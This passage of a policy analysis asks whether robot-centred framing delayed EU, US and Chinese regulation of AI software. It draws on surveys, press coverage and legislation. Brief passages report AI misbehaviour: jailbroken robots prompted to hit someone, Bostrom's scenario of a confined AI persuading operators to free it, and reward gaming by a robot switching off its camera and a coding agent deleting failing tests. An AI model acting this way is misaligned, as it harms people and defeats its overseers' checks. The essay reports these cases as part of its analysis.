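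The subjects of the surveys in the table matter more for the question of delay than the ratings do. The Commission gave the second survey the broader name "autonomous systems", but the key findings in euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC* (2015) are about robots. For example, 72 percent of people thought robots were good for society because they help people. The 2017 survey was much wider. Participation Pool's *Eurobarometer “Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life”* (2017) lists questions about digital skills, online public services and whether people trusted the news stories they saw on social networks. Innovators Magazine reports that 68 percent of people in that survey thought "robots and artificial intelligence" were good for society. Nobody can say how much of the small drop from 72 percent is due to a change of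 opinion and how much to the added words.

Wording can affect people's answers about machine rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 people online about 11 possible rights for AI and robots. For some of the rights, people were more supportive when the researchers described what nobody should do to a machine, such as switch it off, than when they said that machines should have a right.

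The list of possible answers may have had a similar effect in the Parliament's own 2017 consultation. McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans express positive views on AI and robotics* lists data protection among the top four reasons respondents gave for wanting EU-wide rules. Yet the sectors they considered urgent were driverless vehicles, medical robots, care robots, drones and the repair or enhancement of the human body. Respondents worried about data would have had good reason to name banks or social networks too, so the questionnaire probably steered them towards machines.

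The Commission's surveys therefore suggest that its narrow focus on robots lasted from 2012 until some time between late 2014 and early 2017. But survey wording can stay the same after the policy behind it changes. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the Commission still put robots first in the phrase "robots and AI", although the AI Act was already law. In that survey, 62 percent of people had a positive view of "robots and AI" at work, and 74 percent wanted a ban on fully automated decisions there.

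### Newspapers and policy documents

Press coverage of AI risk relied heavily on robots. The Royal Society found that many British news organizations used a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films, whenever they discussed AI safety. It attributed this partly to commercial pressure, since editors short of time and money choose familiar, alarming images. About 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to discuss AI safety and then published an open letter. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* mocked the resulting wave of articles for headlines evoking skeletal androids. Scientific American ran even a sympathetic interview with a founder of the Future of Life Institute under the title *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, with a picture of a robot arm.

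These are examples and not a count. In 2018 the Royal Society could cite only one systematic study of press coverage over time, limited to the New York Times, and called for studies of British media.

The evidence about what the public believed is better. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25 percent mentioned robots and 42 percent described computers doing things such as learning or making decisions, so robots were a common picture of AI, though not the usual one. But the World Economic Forum (2017) reported that participants in research for the Royal Society thought robots in the home and driverless cars were riskier than AI in policing or healthcare, mainly because they feared physical injury.

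Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, examined about 40 policy documents with "artificial intelligence" in their titles, written by governments, companies and other organizations between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57 percent compared AI to human thought or behaviour. AI researchers, whom they surveyed separately, preferred definitions based on what a system does. Krafft and colleagues feared that policymakers who define AI by its likeness to humans would focus on future machines and overlook systems already in use. Some city employees, for instance, did not count automatic licence plate readers as AI, although 80 percent of the researchers did.

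This is evidence of a human framing, not a robot framing, because a program can imitate human reasoning without a body. One of the definitions that Krafft and colleagues classed as humanlike came from a British parliamentary committee's 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, so the definition evidently hadn't kept the committee from investigating software. The researchers surveyed disagreed most about a robot, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Only 60 percent considered it AI, while 93 percent considered Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to be AI.

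The sample also leaves out documents with only "robotics" in the title, such as the Parliament's 2017 resolution, which uses "robot" far more often than "AI". The sample cannot show how policymakers divided their attention between robots and software.

### Whether robots displaced work on software

The same British committee had published a report called *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in October 2016. The committee turned to algorithms within 19 months, so its work on robots can hardly have delayed it for long.

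The European Parliament is a stricter test of whether the robot framing delayed attention to software. On 14 March 2017, less than four weeks after its robotics resolution, it adopted a resolution on big data and fundamental rights that called for measures to reduce discrimination by algorithms. A different committee had prepared this resolution, so civil liberties specialists were working on algorithms while the legal affairs committee worked on robots. This is roughly what Baumgartner and colleagues would expect of a large institution.

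The legal affairs committee, which made electronic personhood famous, also kept working on software. From the end of 2015 it shared responsibility for a directive on contracts for digital content and services, which the EU adopted in 2019. The directive gives a consumer who buys a faulty program the right to have it fixed or, failing that, to pay less or end the contract. It covers only dealings between consumers and suppliers, but it is binding law on software.

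If the focus on robots displaced any subject, the most likely one is automated contracts, which the Parliament mentioned in 2017 but made no recommendations about. A committee less occupied with care robots and drones might have proposed a rule, or it might have concluded, as Koops and colleagues had in 2010, that existing law was good enough for the programs of the time.

The claim that the robot framing delayed attention to software fits the United Nations talks on weapons better than it fits anything in the EU. Those talks left out software that proposes targets to an officer.

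### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China had a debate on electronic personhood like Europe's. If that debate held the EU back, both countries should have moved faster.

China regulated recommendation algorithms and generative AI before the EU did. Its internet regulator and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics and must register algorithms that could influence public opinion. The EU's nearest equivalent, in the Digital Services Act, began to apply to the largest platforms about a year and a half later. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT and two years before the EU's duties for model developers. The Chinese generative AI rules cover services offered to the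 public in China and include duties about training data.

But China was at least as keen on robots as Europe, and its government had named robotics a priority industry in 2015. A simpler explanation for its speed in regulating chatbots and recommendation feeds is that its regulators could issue rules themselves, without a vote in a parliament or the agreement of 27 governments. They also already controlled online content closely, and regulating these systems was an obvious extension of that work.

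The United States acted unevenly. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and has enforced it since July 2023. The EU's corresponding requirements will not apply until December 2027. Congress did not pass an algorithmic accountability bill introduced in 2019. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, five months after the EU's duties for such models.

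The EU first adopted rules on automated decisions in general in 1995, before either country. The comparison is imperfect because American legislators also had robots to consider, namely drones and driverless cars. Still, the order in which the three acted matches their methods of lawmaking much better than it matches their interest in robots.

### The complaint that robots are now neglected

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) made the opposite complaint in *Embodied AI*, arguing that policymakers had neglected AI systems with bodies. They described an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of machines that combine a robot's hardware with the kind of model behind a chatbot. One of their concerns was jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Researchers have shown that robots inherit this weakness from the language models that control them, so an attacker could prompt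 a robot to hit someone.

Perlo and colleagues reviewed policies in the United States, the EU and the UK. They rated how well existing rules covered 12 risks for each of three technologies: traditional robots, driverless vehicles and AI agents without bodies. For five of the risks, they found a serious lack of rules for all three technologies, so these gaps did not depend on whether the technology had a body. Three of the five risks were economic (lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power). The other two were people's emotional attachment to machines and the transformation of society as a whole.

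Perlo and colleagues found the strongest rules for physical injury and for the misuse of data. The rules on injury came mostly from laws on cars, drones and factory machines, and they noted little comparable rulemaking for agents without bodies. In the EU, robots could fall under two laws at once. Perlo and colleagues complained that the machinery regulation required manufacturers to keep certain safety records for a year, while the AI Act required at least six months. A manufacturer could satisfy both laws by keeping the records for a year, so the conflict is smaller than they suggest.

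The state of robot law makes it harder to believe the simple claim that robots took up the time legislators owed to software. If they had, we would expect good laws on robots. Driverless cars have such laws in some places, including Britain, where a 2024 law makes an authorized company responsible for how a car drives itself. Far less law covers humanoid carers that learn in people's homes. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution drew a great deal of attention to such machines, but the European Commission declined to propose the law that Parliament had requested.

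The complaint also suggests that attention to software can delay attention to robots. Since ChatGPT, governments have concentrated on chatbots and the models behind them. Perlo and colleagues expect that a robot disaster or a sudden breakthrough may be needed to change this. They concede, however, that many of the risks they describe come from the underlying models. Making those models safer would also reduce some of the risks from robots, but it would not prevent a worn joint from failing or a robot's hand from gripping too hard.

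### Early warnings about AI without a body

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known early warning about AI without a body. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could gain power through abilities such as hacking, persuasion and strategic planning, none of which requires a body. He also discussed at length how a system confined to a computer might persuade its operators to release it.

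In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied risks from AI. His article that month, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2014), compared the state of research to climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had collected the first evidence but there was no consensus. The World Economic Forum illustrated the article with the hand of a humanoid robot.

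Policymakers heard these warnings. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI discussed superintelligence and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on current policy, because experts did not expect general AI for at least several decades. In the European Parliament, Delvaux included a warning about human survival in her draft, but other members removed it.

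The forecasts of the time made this reaction reasonable. At the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, the median guess for when AI would reach human level was 2045, and some researchers thought it would take hundreds of years. The Parliament wanted its robot law to cover questions foreseeable over 10 to 15 years, which meant until 2032 at the latest, 13 years before the median forecast. The Future of Life Institute replied that research should begin early because nobody knew the date, and that even a small risk justified some insurance. That was a good argument for funding research, which governments could have done more of, but it was less helpful to someone drafting a liability rule in 2017.

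Robot pictures may still have made the warnings easier to dismiss, since a member of parliament who associates AI risk with the Terminator will probably treat it as science fiction. But a robot can also be a useful example. Perlo and colleagues point out that many of the founding papers on safe AI use imaginary robots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, describes a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it sees no mess and so learns to switch off its own camera. The problem is in how the system learns, and a coding agent that deletes the tests it cannot pass has the same fault.

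Lobbying better explains what happened after 2021. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The objections of France, Germany and Italy in November 2023 also served companies building models. This pressure affected how strict the rules became and perhaps how long they took. But companies had no reason to lobby against rules that nobody was considering, so the lobbying does not show that anyone had overlooked models.

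### Attention, definitions and binding law

The robot framing probably did delay attention to software agents in one part of European policy, the debate about liability and legal status, perhaps from about 2014, when RoboLaw advised the Parliament, until the Commission changed its approach in 2018. It did not delay financial regulators or data protection lawyers, who were already dealing with programs. For general-purpose models, there was almost no delay, because there was little to pay attention to before GPT-3 appeared, and by then the Commission's main AI policy was no longer about robots.

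The effect on **definitions** is easier to see. In 2017 the Parliament asked for a definition of a smart robot that required a physical support, and it took another 14 months for the Commission to adopt a description of AI that clearly included software on its own. Proposals on strict liability continued to focus mainly on machines until at least 2020. Those proposals never became law, so the definitions wasted time and thought more than they deprived anyone of legal protection. A legal definition of models came late for other reasons, mainly that the models were new and the Commission relied on product law.

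There is little evidence that the robot framing delayed binding law on software. The Parliament's requests on robots led to no statute that a law on software had to wait for, and most of the time the AI Act has taken is due to negotiation, transition periods and missing technical standards. In product liability, the robot debate may have sped up the rules on software, because the Parliament's worry about robots that learn led the Commission to ask experts about liability for new technology. The debate was not the only reason for the 2024 directive, but it gave legislators a familiar kind of injury to consider, such as a broken arm, and they could not easily settle who should compensate the victim without deciding who was liable for the software.
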